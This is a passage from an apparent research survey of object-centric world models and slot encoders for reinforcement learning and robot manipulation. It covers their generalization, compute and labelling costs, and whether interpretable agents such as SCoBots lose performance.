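With the same vision network, slots add about 20 points under new textures and new lighting in simulation. This is good evidence that object structure can help beyond pretraining. However, the Slot Attention layer was separately trained on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, and carries information between frames, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched. The slots also give the policy far fewer vectors, which leaves less irrelevant detail for it to rely on. A test with ten vectors that summarize fixed regions of the image would show whether the gain comes from objects or just from compression.

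With distractors in simulation, slots score 18 points below patches from the same network and 44 points below Theia. Averaged over the three simulated shifts, Theia scores 47 percent and slots trained without robot video score 46 percent, so whether slots look useful again depends on the baseline.

On the real arm, slots perform better under both shifts. Each figure comes from 48 trials, and a 21-point gap is larger than chance would normally produce with that many. However, part of the lead is not due to the shifts, since Chapin and colleagues report that slots did 20 percent better than DINOv2 patches without any shift.

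Training the slots on robot video changes the results about as much as introducing slots did. It raises success with simulated distractors from 21 to 46 percent and lowers success with new textures from 48 to 36 percent. *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (Chapin, Dellandrea and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, also found a benefit from slots trained this way. On a cheaper arm, slots from a VideoSAUR encoder reached 70 percent success, compared with 50 percent for the best patch features. With ten trials on each of five tasks, that difference is only just larger than chance would explain.

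### Too few slots for the clutter

Chapin and colleagues traced the weakness with distractors to slot merging. When a scene contains more objects than the encoder has slots, features of the new objects leak into the slots for the gripper or the target, so the policy receives relevant and irrelevant features mixed together.

The encoder can take extra slots after training, so a new policy was trained for each of several slot counts from 4 to 20. The success rate with distractors present was 34 percent with 4 slots, 46 percent with the usual 10, and 60 percent with 20.

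The extra slots hurt in scenes without distractors, where success fell from 76 to about 61 percent. Chapin and colleagues suspect the same splitting of objects that hurt *DynaSlots*, along with the larger number of vectors that the policy has to sort through. If a fraction $p$ of scenes contains new clutter, 20 slots beat 10 when

$$0.61(1-p)+0.60p>0.76(1-p)+0.46p$$

which requires $p$ to be above roughly one half. An encoder that chose its number of slots for each scene could avoid this trade-off, and Chapin and colleagues recommend work in that direction.

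They also tried combining DINOv2 with object masks from a segmentation network, but that policy failed to learn. The policy received each object's appearance but not its position, so its failure is weak evidence against segmentation itself.

### New combinations

Feng and colleagues provide most of the evidence about success on combinations. The table omits one of their seven tests, which changed object attributes in LIBERO, a household robot benchmark. FIOC-WM also led in that test. Some of the tests allowed extra training under the new conditions.

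| What changes | Extra training steps | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | EIT | FIOC-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours of objects to push or switch | None | 90% | 95% | 92% | 91% |
| Three objects to push instead of two | None | 81% | 79% | 83% | 86% |
| Pushing and switching in one task | None | 66% | 65% | 73% | 81% |
| Colour and size of a peach (iGibson) | 1 million | 62% | 65% | 70% | 79% |
| Colours, choice and number of objects (LIBERO) | 1 million | 58% | 63% | 65% | 70% |
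| New sequence of kitchen tasks | 200,000 | 59% | 62% | 65% | 73% |

TD-MPC2 scores highest when only the colours of pushed or switched objects change, although Feng and colleagues state that FIOC-WM outperforms the baselines on all generalization tasks. All four agents score at least 90 percent with these colour changes, and the agents on Object Goal similarly handled new distractor colours.

Going from two objects to three seems to favour object structure. DreamerV3 led FIOC-WM by 3 points before the shift and trailed by 5 after it, although both scores vary by about 10 points between runs. On LIBERO, FIOC-WM's lead over DreamerV3 fell from 16 points on one of the training tasks to 12 after the shift. DreamerV3 therefore lost less, and FIOC-WM's higher score after the shift reflects a better agent in general.

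The ablations suggest that much of the advantage comes from parts of the system other than the slots. FIOC-WM's success rate on the new LIBERO tasks drops from 70 to 42 percent without its high-level policy, and to 48 percent if the world model learns from random actions instead of 2,000 episodes collected by trained DreamerV3 agents. Both versions still have slots but do worse than DreamerV3, which succeeds 58 percent of the time. The high-level policy is an especially natural explanation for the results on new sequences of tasks, because it can use familiar interactions in a new order.

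Pretrained features are a possible explanation here too. When Feng and colleagues gave DINO features as input to DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, both still trailed FIOC-WM on the ordinary tasks. But they didn't run those versions on the generalization tests, where pretraining would probably matter most.

FIOC-WM stores an object's constant and changing properties separately, which addresses a weakness of slots. Feng and colleagues used a linear layer to predict object properties from the latents. Grouping DINO features into slots generally made position and velocity easier to recover but tended to make colour and shape harder. Splitting the latent made the constant properties easier to recover again. An agent that has to recognize a green ring as both green and a ring may need this separation, which ordinary slots lack.

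Other studies of unfamiliar scenes did not measure control. Ferraro and colleagues compared reconstructed and predicted images for new pairings of shape and colour, and the Dyn-O paper scored predicted video on held-out Procgen levels. Dittadi and colleagues ran a controlled study of slots under distribution shift in 2022, but as Nazirjonov and colleagues note, it measured how well the slots predict object properties.

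The accuracy with which slots predict object properties can be a poor guide to an agent's success, even without a distribution shift. On Object Goal, Yoon and colleagues recovered object positions almost perfectly from IODINE's slots ($R^2$ of 0.997) but only roughly from Slot Attention's (0.512). Yet the agent with Slot Attention succeeded 98.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.6 percent for the one with IODINE. The agent only had to get near the target, so precise positions mattered less than recognizing the target's colour, and colour was harder to recover from IODINE's slots.

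## Compute, pretraining and labelling

An agent that needs fewer environment steps than another can still take more resources to train. Learning curves plotted against environment steps leave out computing time, most of the work of pretraining a slot encoder, and everything people do by hand.

### More slots, more computation

ObjectZero's graph networks compute a message from every slot to every other slot, so $K$ slots need $K(K-1)$ messages, or 42 for 7 slots and 380 for 20. The dynamics, reward, value and policy models each compute their own messages, and the tree search repeats this work for every state it adds. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* lists the quadratic growth as a limitation.

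An agent that represents the scene as a single vector has no pairs of slots to process. Parameter counts don't reflect this difference, because slot networks apply the same weights to every slot. SOLD and DreamerV3 both have 12 million parameters, but SOLD's decoder produces a separate image and mask for each of up to ten slots, while DreamerV3's produces one image. SOLD's reward, value and policy networks also attend to past slots. With ten slots and five extra tokens per time step, each of these networks processes 225 tokens after 15 steps, whereas DreamerV3 updates a fixed-size memory.

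The size of the latent is also a poor guide to how much compute it needs. Four slots of 128 numbers hold 512 in total, the same as the single vector in SOLD's ablation, but a transformer treats that vector as one token and the slots as four, with 12 ordered pairs among the four.

Patch features are far more expensive than either. DINO-WM predicts 196 patches of 384 numbers each, and a finer grid would have more.

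| Latent | Vectors | Numbers in total | Ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vector | 1 | 512 | 0 |
| Four slots | 4 | 512 | 12 |
| Seven slots | 7 | 896 | 42 |
| Twenty slots | 20 | 2,560 | 380 |
| DINO-WM's patches | 196 | 75,264 | 38,220 |
| A 16 by 16 grid of patches | 256 | 98,304 | 65,280 |

Predicting slots should therefore take more compute than predicting a single vector and much less than predicting patches. But many slot encoders have to compute the patches first. The DINOSAUR encoder in ObjectZero turns each image into 784 patch features of 768 numbers each, about 602,000 numbers in total, and compresses them into five slots of 64 numbers each. Slots save compute only after that step, so they save a lot when an agent encodes one image and then imagines hundreds of futures, but little when it encodes each frame and acts on it immediately.

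### Training time

The best measurements of training time come from Zhang and colleagues, who timed OC-STORM on one RTX 3090 graphics card. The table gives their figures for 100,000 decisions in an Atari game with three annotated objects.

| Version | Decisions per second | Training updates per second | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM (pixels only) | 114 | 8.1 | 3.67 hours |
| Objects only | 32 | 7.8 | 4.46 hours |
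| OC-STORM (pixels and objects) | 28 | 5.3 | 6.27 hours |

OC-STORM takes 71 percent longer than STORM, or 2.6 extra hours. The segmentation network accounts for less than a third of the increase, because it lengthens data collection from a quarter of an hour to about 1 hour. Training a world model on both pixels and objects adds the other 1.8 hours.

The version without pixels trains almost as fast as STORM, and nearly all of the extra time goes to segmentation. A more readable agent would therefore take only 22 percent longer to train than STORM, at least in games like Boxing and Pong that it can learn from object vectors alone.

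More objects make training slower. On an RTX 4090, one OC-STORM training step took 180 milliseconds with two objects and 332 with ten, in a scene that Zhang and colleagues constructed for the test. Almost all of the increase came from imagined rollouts, which went from 113 to 257 milliseconds, while segmentation went from 11 to 15. Each extra object added about 15 milliseconds to the rollouts between two and four objects, and about 19 between four and ten. This growth is much closer to linear than quadratic, so computation over pairs of objects does not dominate rollout time at ten objects, though it might at fifty.

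OC-STORM still takes less GPU time than some unstructured world models. Zhang and colleagues list 0.2 days on an RTX 4090 for OC-STORM, 0.4 for TWM and 2.9 for DIAMOND. They list 0.1 days for DreamerV3, half the figure for OC-STORM, but because the figures are rounded to one decimal place, OC-STORM could take anywhere from about 1 to 5 times as long. DreamerV3 also uses a different software framework, which may affect the comparison.

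The equivalent figures are missing for agents that learn their own slots. Mosbach and colleagues trained SOLD on a single A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, but published neither training times nor memory use for SOLD or its baselines. The card's capacity is only an upper limit on SOLD's memory use. Spieler and colleagues used an RTX A6000 for Slot-MPC and also gave no training time.

ObjectZero has no published training time either. It uses the same search as EfficientZeroV2 and learned at about the same speed in environment steps, so timing the two agents on the same hardware would show fairly directly how much training time the slots and graph networks add.

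### Planning time

Slots save the most computation during planning. Nam and colleagues timed C-JEPA and DINO-WM on PushT under identical settings, using one L40s GPU. C-JEPA took 673 seconds for 50 trials and DINO-WM took 5,763, so C-JEPA was 8.6 times faster. Its success rate was less than 3 percentage points lower.

C-JEPA's input at each time step consists of four slots plus the tokens for action and proprioception. These total 768 numbers, about 1 percent of the size of DINO-WM's latent. Planning speeds up by less than a factor of 100, probably because some of the work, such as running DINOv2 on the camera image, is the same for both models, and because graphics cards are less efficient on very small inputs.

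Spieler and colleagues report a much larger difference for Slot-MPC. The table gives the time to plan one step on an RTX A6000.

| Planner | Meta-World | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| Slot-MPC, gradients | 0.42 s | 0.48 s |
| Slot-MPC, sampled plans | 4.22 s | 5.19 s |
| DINO-WM, sampled plans | 144.37 s | 145.30 s |

On Meta-World, Slot-MPC is 344 times faster than DINO-WM, but a factor of ten in that speedup comes from planning with gradients instead of sampling. The gradient planner adjusts one action sequence three times, while the sampling version runs five rounds of 64 sequences each.

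The remaining factor of 34 also reflects differences other than slots, since DINO-WM used its default search settings and received images 224 pixels wide, compared with 64 for Slot-MPC. C-JEPA's factor of 8.6 is a better estimate of what slots save. The sampling version almost never completed a task, so its speed has little practical value.

Both studies compare slots with patches, the alternative that requires the most compute. Spieler and colleagues also tested a single-vector version of their agent but published no planning time for it. It was probably at least as fast as Slot-MPC, because its predictor processed one vector instead of four.

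Even Slot-MPC's fast planner makes only about two decisions per second. OC-STORM's policy network takes about 4 milliseconds per decision on an RTX 4090, so an agent that has to react quickly may be better off without planning. On the two Meta-World tasks, planning added 0.42 seconds per step, but Slot-MPC's imitation policy succeeded just as often without it.

### Pretraining the slot encoder

Even SOLD's learning curves, with their offset for pretraining, count each frame only once, although the encoder trains on it many times.

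| Encoder | Frames | Training updates | Batch size | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVi, for SOLD | about 1 million | 400,000 | 64 | at least 25 |
| SLATE, for ObjectZero | 1 million | 3.1 million | 32 | 100 |
| DINOSAUR, for ObjectZero | 300,000 | 500,000 | 64 | 107 |

STORM and OC-STORM make 100,000 updates to their world models in a full Atari run, so SLATE gets about 30 times as many before ObjectZero takes its first action. The updates involve different networks and amounts of data, so this is not a ratio of computing times, but pretraining could easily take longer than the reinforcement learning that follows. At an assumed 10 updates per second, pretraining would take 11 hours for SOLD's encoder and 87 hours for SLATE.

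Researchers can spread the compute used to pretrain an encoder by reusing it across agents, as *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* did for ObjectZero, ROCA and an agent based on PPO.

Random play is an easy way to collect pretraining frames because it needs neither a person nor a trained policy. When it misses scenes that matter, such as the lifted blocks in SOLD's Pick tasks, one remedy is to keep training the encoder alongside the agent, as Mosbach and colleagues did. This takes more compute because the agent has to keep recomputing each frame's slots as the encoder changes, whereas with a frozen encoder it could compute them once and store them.

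Better data also takes resources to collect. A full account of the resources FIOC-WM used on LIBERO would include those used to train the DreamerV3 agents that collected its data. These agents are also among the baselines that FIOC-WM was meant to beat.

Slot-MPC takes no online steps during training, but it needs expert demonstrations, which a count of online steps leaves out. Spieler and colleagues got theirs from Meta-World's built-in expert policies and from MimicGen, a system that generates robot demonstrations. For a new task on a real robot, a person would probably have to provide at least some of the demonstrations.

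### Annotated frames

OC-STORM needs six annotated frames for each Atari game and twelve for each boss in Hollow Knight, but no pretraining on each game.

Zhang and colleagues annotated 77 objects across the 26 Atari games. With six frames per game, this comes to at most 462 outlines. If each outline takes one minute, the whole benchmark takes less than 8 hours to label, and Pong, with three objects, takes at most 18 minutes. This is short compared with the training time, but a person has to repeat the work for each new game and know which objects matter.

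Zhang and colleagues compare the annotations to telling a player the rules. They argue that people also struggle with a game nobody has explained to them, so they see no reason to withhold the key objects from an agent. This argument is sensible if the goal is a good agent for a particular game, but the comparison with STORM is still uneven because STORM gets no annotations.

Using fewer annotated frames made performance less reliable in Boxing and Pong, even though a single frame of either game can show every object, which may not be true of Hollow Knight.

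Zhang and colleagues also tried to avoid labelling in Hollow Knight by running SAM, a general segmentation network, without prompts. It roughly separated the objects, but the segments often had the wrong scale or didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the game. Text prompts also avoid the need to draw outlines, but Zhang and colleagues note that GroundingDINO, a text-prompted detector, performs poorly on unusual targets such as a video game's player character.

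### Choosing the slots

Slot encoders can learn without labels, but someone still has to choose the number of slots. SOLD uses between two and ten, depending on the environment. Nam and colleagues use four for PushT and seven for the CLEVRER videos. ObjectZero needs as many slots as the largest number of objects that can appear in an image.

Having enough slots for the largest possible number of objects is safe but can waste computation. If scenes usually have five objects and occasionally twenty, the graph networks compute 380 messages at every step, although 20 messages would usually be enough. With too few slots, the encoder merges objects, which lowered success in the robot tests with distractors.

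Finding a good number of slots by trial and error multiplies the amount of pretraining. SOLD learns a separate starting vector for each slot, so every new slot count requires a new encoder. Trying three counts with SOLD's settings would take 1.2 million pretraining updates. Finding out which encoder works best would then require training agents.

Researchers also have to choose the type of encoder. ObjectZero uses SLATE for simple synthetic scenes and DINOSAUR for more realistic ones. Nazirjonov and colleagues point out that researchers choose encoders by their FG-ARI and mBO scores, which both require the true outline of every object. A simulator provides these outlines automatically, but a person has to draw them for a real robot's images, so even an encoder that learns without labels may need them for testing.

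The scores may not be enough to choose between two encoders. They predicted planning success poorly in OGBench-Cube, and in a scene like that the reliable way to compare encoders is to train a world model on each and test the plans.

Unstructured agents often need less tuning than object-centric ones. In the ObjectZero experiments, EfficientZeroV2 ran with its default settings, while each model-free object-centric agent had a hyperparameter search. Reported training times usually cover only the final runs, not such searches.

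### A budget for Pong

Suppose STORM reaches a certain score in Pong after 100,000 decisions, and OC-STORM reaches the same score after 70,000. The 70,000 figure and the labelling time of one minute per outline are assumptions. The computing times follow from the measurements on the RTX 3090.

| Item | STORM | OC-STORM |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions needed | 100,000 | 70,000 (assumed) |
| Collecting data | 0.24 hours | 0.72 hours |
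| Training | 3.43 hours | 3.67 hours |
| Total computing time | 3.67 hours | 4.39 hours |
| Drawing 18 outlines | none | 0.30 hours (assumed) |

OC-STORM needs 30 percent fewer decisions but 20 percent more computing time. To equalize computing time, it would have to reach the score within about 58,500 decisions, or 41 percent fewer.

OC-STORM doesn't need its pixel branch for Pong. If the agent drops that branch and still needs only 70,000 decisions, its computing time falls to 3.1 hours. Even with labelling time added, the total is less than STORM's.

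The comparison also changes if the game can't run faster than real time. At Hollow Knight's speed of nine decisions per second, STORM's 100,000 decisions would take 3.1 hours and the full OC-STORM's 70,000 would take 2.2, long enough for segmentation to run during play without adding time. Assuming the same training times as in Pong, STORM would finish after 6.5 hours and the full OC-STORM after 5.8, although OC-STORM would still need more computation on the graphics card.

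An agent that has to pretrain its own slot encoder must first make up the computing time spent on pretraining. If it needs 30 percent fewer decisions than STORM and takes no longer per decision, which is a generous assumption, it saves 1.1 hours on each task. If pretraining takes the 11 hours assumed for SOLD's encoder, the agent has to reuse the encoder on about ten tasks before it saves any computing time.

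## Whether an interpretability tax blocks adoption

Most world models still use an unstructured latent. One possible explanation is that readable agents play worse, so people who care about the score avoid them. This explanation needs four premises:

1. Object-centric latents are easier for a person to interpret.
2. Agents that use them score lower at an equal budget.
3. No cheaper method gives the same insight into an unstructured agent.
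4. The lost score is the reason few people use object-centric agents.

All four conditions have to hold. For instance, if people could learn as much from an easy analysis of DreamerV3 as they do from slots, they would have no reason to accept a lower score.

Parts of the argument appear in work on readable Atari agents. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) describes a trade-off between performance and interpretability in choosing between a neural network and a decision tree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff et al., 2025) concludes that symbolic representations are more interpretable but struggle with tasks that need fine spatial reasoning. Neither paper claims that this trade-off keeps people from using readable agents.

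In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that people often assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability without showing that it exists. When the data have meaningful features, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones, and developers can improve an interpretable model because they can see its mistakes. Her best-known example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again, from a table whose columns already have meanings. An agent that receives pixels has to find the meaningful features first. Her argument is therefore a good reason to measure the trade-off in reinforcement learning, but it doesn't rule one out.

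### What SOLD's attention maps show

Mosbach and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that slots make an agent's decisions easier to follow. They took one episode of the fixed-target pushing task and coloured each object by how much attention the actor paid to its slot. To combine the actor's four transformer layers, they used a method called Attention Rollout, which multiplies the layers' attention weights:

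$$\tilde A=\hat A_4\hat A_3\hat A_2\hat A_1,\qquad \hat A_\ell=\tfrac12(A_\ell+I)$$

Here $A_\ell$ holds the attention weights of layer $\ell$, and the identity matrix $I$ accounts for the part of each token that bypasses attention. The result estimates how much of each slot reaches the token that determines the action.

The map highlights the robot, the cube it has to push and the goal marker, and mostly leaves out the distractors. This is the desired pattern, and a person can check it at a glance.

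However, the map doesn't prove that the highlighted slots caused the action. An attention weight measures how strongly a token draws from a slot, but the slot's effect also depends on the vector it passes on. A slot with 60 percent of the attention contributes little if that vector is close to zero, and a slot with 5 percent can still change the action. Attention Rollout doesn't account for these vectors or the feedforward layers. SOLD's penalty on older slots also lowers their weights whether or not they matter. A stronger test would replace a distractor's slot with an empty one and check that the action stays the same, then replace the cube's slot and check that the action changes.

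A good score doesn't guarantee an interpretable latent either. On PushT, planning worked about as well with poorly separated slots as with clean ones once the world model had proprioception and was trained with an object hidden. OC-STORM's policy also receives a code for the whole frame and may rely on that code, so the object vectors need not explain its actions.

An agent can even depend on something that its readable input leaves out, so inspecting that input would not reveal the dependence. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues trained an agent on Riverraid, a game about flying along a river, with everything except the objects blacked out, including the river. It scored 7,939, about the same as the 7,849 of an agent that saw the full image. When the researchers straightened the river, the first agent's score fell to 2,904, while the agent with the full image still scored 6,689. The first agent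 had apparently learned the river's original course by playing.

Object-centric latents are easier to inspect, but it is less clear how well they explain decisions. A direct test would be to have people predict an agent's next action with and without access to its slots, but Mosbach and colleagues did not run one.

### Agents that act through named properties

Slots still need a decoder before a person can interpret them. Other agents are more restricted and must base their actions on named properties, such as the ball's height or the distance between two paddles. If interpretability lowers performance, the drop should be easiest to see in these agents.

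Delfosse and colleagues built such agents for Atari and called them SCoBots. They work in three steps:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with their type, position, size, colour and orientation.
2. A set of fixed functions computes relations between them, such as distance and speed.
3. A decision tree chooses the action from these numbers.

Decision trees are hard to train directly with reinforcement learning, so a small neural network learns the policy first, and an algorithm called VIPER then turns that policy into a tree. A person can follow the tree from the root to the chosen action. In one state of the game Skiing, for example, the agent steers right because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

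The SCoBots experiment compared guided and unguided SCoBots with a pixel agent on nine games, training all of them with PPO for 20 million frames with three seeds. For the guided version, an expert removed properties that seemed irrelevant and sometimes added extra rewards. The unguided version therefore gives a fairer measure of the performance cost, which is the pixel agent's score minus the unguided agent's.

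| Game | Pixel agent | SCoBots, unguided | Cost | SCoBots, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | −2,953 | 5,043 |
| Bowling | 102.2 | 106.6 | −4.4 | 137.4 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | −6.8 | 69.0 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | +0.8 | 32.9 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | −1,987 | 4,050 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | −0.8 | 17.5 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | −218 | 2,411 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | 0 | −6,530 |
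| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | −3.3 | 0.0 |

The unguided agents score higher than the pixel agents in seven games and lower only in Freeway. The gap in Asterix is about eight times its standard error, while most of the others are small enough to be chance. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots perform at least on par with pixel agents. That fits the unguided results fairly well, but not the guided agent in Boxing, which scored 21 points less than the pixel agent. The expert had removed the boxers' previous positions and every relation except distance, probably including something the agent needed.

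The pixel agent is also a weaker baseline than it could have been. In an older version of the Atari environment, the researchers' own pixel agent scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo, far more than any SCoBot. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the newer version randomly repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. But only the older setup clipped rewards, a common way to stabilize training. Without SCoBots results from the older version, it is unclear how much of their lead would remain.

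The object extractor, OCAtari, gave SCoBots a further advantage because it reads objects from the game's memory almost perfectly. The comparison therefore measures the performance lost by deciding through named properties, but not the difficulty of finding the objects. Delfosse and colleagues partly tested the effect of imperfect extraction by hiding 5 percent of the objects and adding errors of about 3 pixels to the positions. With these errors, agents that used a neural network instead of the tree learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo.

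Designers also have to supply the tree with relations such as distances, which a neural network can work out from positions. Without the relations, the tree did worse in six games, while the neural version did noticeably worse only in Seaquest.

### The shortcut in Pong

The most useful result from SCoBots was the discovery of a mistake in Pong, where the decision tree chose its moves mainly from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions have a correlation of 99.6 percent.

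Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The SCoBots and the pixel agents both dropped to the level of random play, so the pixel agents had learned the same shortcut. Earlier importance maps, which mark the parts of the image that affect a decision, had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the pixel agents had seemed to be playing sensibly. This is a good reason to be careful with SOLD's attention maps too.

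The researchers easily fixed the problem by removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the agent. It then played well with and without a visible opponent and scored 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 before.

Guidance also helped in Kangaroo, where the player is meant to climb to her child at the top but can earn more points by punching monkeys at the bottom. The pixel agent and the unguided SCoBot both learned to stay and punch. The guided agent, which received an extra reward for moving toward the child, completed the level. In Skiing, the first extra reward the researchers tried produced an agent that stopped between the flags, so they had to add a reward for speed.

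These cases support Rudin's point that people can improve a model when they see what it does wrong. However, the pixel agents did not get the extra rewards, though they could have. The higher scores in Kangaroo and Skiing therefore don't show that a readable agent learns better from the same reward.

### When a list of properties loses the score

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues found much larger costs when they trained PPO on a plain list of OCAtari's object properties. They compared this agent with one trained on ordinary grayscale images and another trained on "planes", black-and-white images that each show the positions of one type of object. Each agent trained for 40 million frames with three seeds. The table gives results for eight of the games, and the cost is the score with grayscale images minus the score with the property list.

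| Game | Images | Property list | Cost of the list | Planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 565 | 199 | +366 | 526 |
| Bowling | 67.0 | 61.9 | +5.1 | 63.3 |
| Boxing | 96.3 | 100.0 | −3.7 | 99.1 |
| Breakout | 290 | 49 | +241 | 380 |
| Freeway | 31.8 | 30.4 | +1.4 | 33.2 |
| Frostbite | 46.9 | 62.5 | −15.6 | 48.8 |
| MsPacman | 3,174 | 1,697 | +1,478 | 7,188 |
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0 | 21.0 |

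The list lowers the score by 83 percent in Breakout, 65 percent in Amidar and 47 percent in MsPacman, and the confidence intervals don't overlap in any of the three games. The differences are small in the other five games. Four of these also appear in the SCoBots comparison, which found little or no loss in performance in them. The nine SCoBots games include no mazes, which Delfosse and colleagues name as a limitation of their approach.

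The missing maze probably doesn't explain the low score in MsPacman, since the planes also leave it out and scored more than twice as high as the ordinary images. Blüml and colleagues attribute the loss to too much compression, which removes the spatial relations between objects. An image keeps those relations even when it shows only the objects. The two agents also use different networks, and the list covers two frames of history while the images cover four, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

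The planes matter for the tax argument because a person can still see where each type of object is. Their scores suggest that an agent can use a fairly readable input without a large loss in performance. However, training on the planes took 6 to 10 hours per seed, compared with 2 to 4 for ordinary images and less than 2 for the list.

Named properties also did not prevent the Pong shortcut. When the opponent stood still after returning the ball, the agent with the property list fell from 21 to −21, the worst possible score, while the agent with ordinary images fell to −4. An agent that saw the image with the background removed still scored 20. The property list gives the opponent's vertical position as a single number, which probably makes the shortcut easier to learn.

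The object list was more useful when colours changed. In Boxing with recoloured fighters, the pixel agent's score dropped from 96 to −2, while the agent with the list stayed at 100. This is partly because the second agent didn't have to recognise the fighters itself. An extractor that identifies objects from camera images might also fail on new colours.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, using about 30 variations of 17 Atari games, most of them simpler than the originals. Every kind of agent lost part of its score. SCoBots lost the least, at 20 percent overall, but IMPALA, a pixel agent, averaged above the human reference score on the variations. An interpretable agent can therefore lose less of its score when a game changes without scoring higher than a pixel agent.

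Together with the slot results, this shows that scores are lower for some formats and tasks but not for others. Readability alone can't explain the pattern, because the planes are readable and did well.

### Reading objects out of an unstructured latent

People can also look for objects in the latent of an existing agent. They usually use a linear probe, a simple regression that predicts something like a ball's position from the latent. The agent's weights stay fixed, so probing doesn't reduce its reward.

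Researchers score probes with

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat y_i$ the probe's prediction and $\bar y$ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probes two unstructured world models, DIAMOND and IRIS. IRIS turns each frame into 16 discrete tokens and predicts them with a transformer. The probes used 10,000 frames per game and true values from the game's memory.

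| Quantity | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, ball's horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Breakout, ball's vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Breakout, paddle position | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pong, ball position | – | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Both models clearly encode the ball, which a linear probe can't find in the raw pixels. The perfect score for the paddle is less informative, because a probe on the raw pixels also gets one.

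In Breakout, an $R^2$ of 0.85 means that the probe's typical error is $\sqrt{1-0.85}$, or 39 percent, of the standard deviation of the ball's position. If the ball were equally likely to be anywhere across the 160-pixel screen, that error would be about 18 pixels, roughly the width of the paddle. In Pong, the same calculation gives about 17 percent. The probes are therefore accurate enough to follow the ball in Pong but not to judge a close catch in Breakout.

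Zhang also tested whether IRIS uses this information. The test pushed the model's internal state along the direction that the probe associates with a quantity:

$$h'=h+\alpha\hat w$$

where $h$ is the internal state, $\hat w$ the probe's direction and $\alpha$ the size of the push. Larger pushes changed the predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses the direction. But a larger push in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more, and the study reports no comparison with random directions. It also measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the right place.

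Robot tasks give similar results. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), probes recover several physical quantities from the latent of LeWM, the single-vector model from the PushT generalization tests. On OGBench-Cube, however, they recover the block's rotation poorly, both for LeWM and for the two other unstructured models tested. The developers also trained a decoder that lets people view LeWM's latent as an image, although LeWM itself is not trained to reconstruct images.

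*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares probes with success on PushT for LeWM and three modified versions.

| Model | State $R^2$ | Success |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.90 | 49.3% |
| Inverse-only | 0.89 | 64.0% |
| All-heads | 0.89 | 71.3% |
| DA-LeWM | 0.90 | 92.7% |

DA-LeWM, the best model, succeeds in over 90 percent of trials, yet a linear probe can still recover most of the state from its latent, which is as easy to read as the worst model's. This weakens the argument for an interpretability tax. It also shows a limit of probes, since they didn't detect whatever makes the models differ so much in control.

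Probes also need labels, which are harder to get outside a simulator. They detect only what people think to test for, whereas a slot decoder may reveal an object nobody expected to matter. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It breaks a latent down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, but a person still has to work out what each feature means.

The main limitation of probes is that they don't show which information an agent uses. In the Pong example, a probe could show that a pixel agent encodes the ball without revealing that the agent follows the opponent. The decision tree exposed this shortcut more directly than ordinary slots with a neural policy would have. Probes are still a serious alternative to slots for finding out where objects are, and probing requires far fewer resources. Neither method is enough to explain why an agent acts without experiments that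 change the input.

### What the largest world models use

The best-known large world models of 2025 do not use object slots, as far as their developers have described them.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 represents video as a grid of patch features. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of internet video by having it predict the features of hidden regions, then added a model of a robot's actions using less than 62 hours of robot video. Dreamer 4, the successor to DreamerV3, compresses each frame into a fixed set of learned tokens, and no training objective ties a token to an object. Google DeepMind has not published a detailed description of Genie 3, but according to the announcement, the model generates worlds frame by frame and doesn't rely on an explicit 3D representation.

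These groups mostly give scale and speed as their reasons. Dreamer 4's developers emphasize that the model learns most of its knowledge from unlabelled video and runs in real time on one graphics card. They also present its accurate prediction of object interactions in Minecraft as a major advance, so they value one of the main benefits people expect from slots, but they pursued it without using slots. Zidan and colleagues likewise credit large-scale self-supervised pretraining for the progress of V-JEPA 2, Genie and Cosmos.

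None of these reasons is that slots scored lower. The developers seem to have chosen formats that already worked with large amounts of varied video, though this is an inference. They may also have expected slots to score lower without writing it down.

### Other reasons for low adoption

The clearest published statement about adoption comes from a study of simplified Atari games, in which Blüml and colleagues write that pixel-based agents spread because people can apply them to new tasks without expert knowledge. They state this as background and don't test it, but the SCoBots experiments fit it well. For the guided agents, an expert had to choose among 13 kinds of property and relation for each game, and the choice for Boxing made the agent worse. DreamerV3 avoids this set-up work by using the same configuration across tasks. Set-up work is a weaker explanation for agents such as OC-STORM,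 which needs only a few annotated frames per game.

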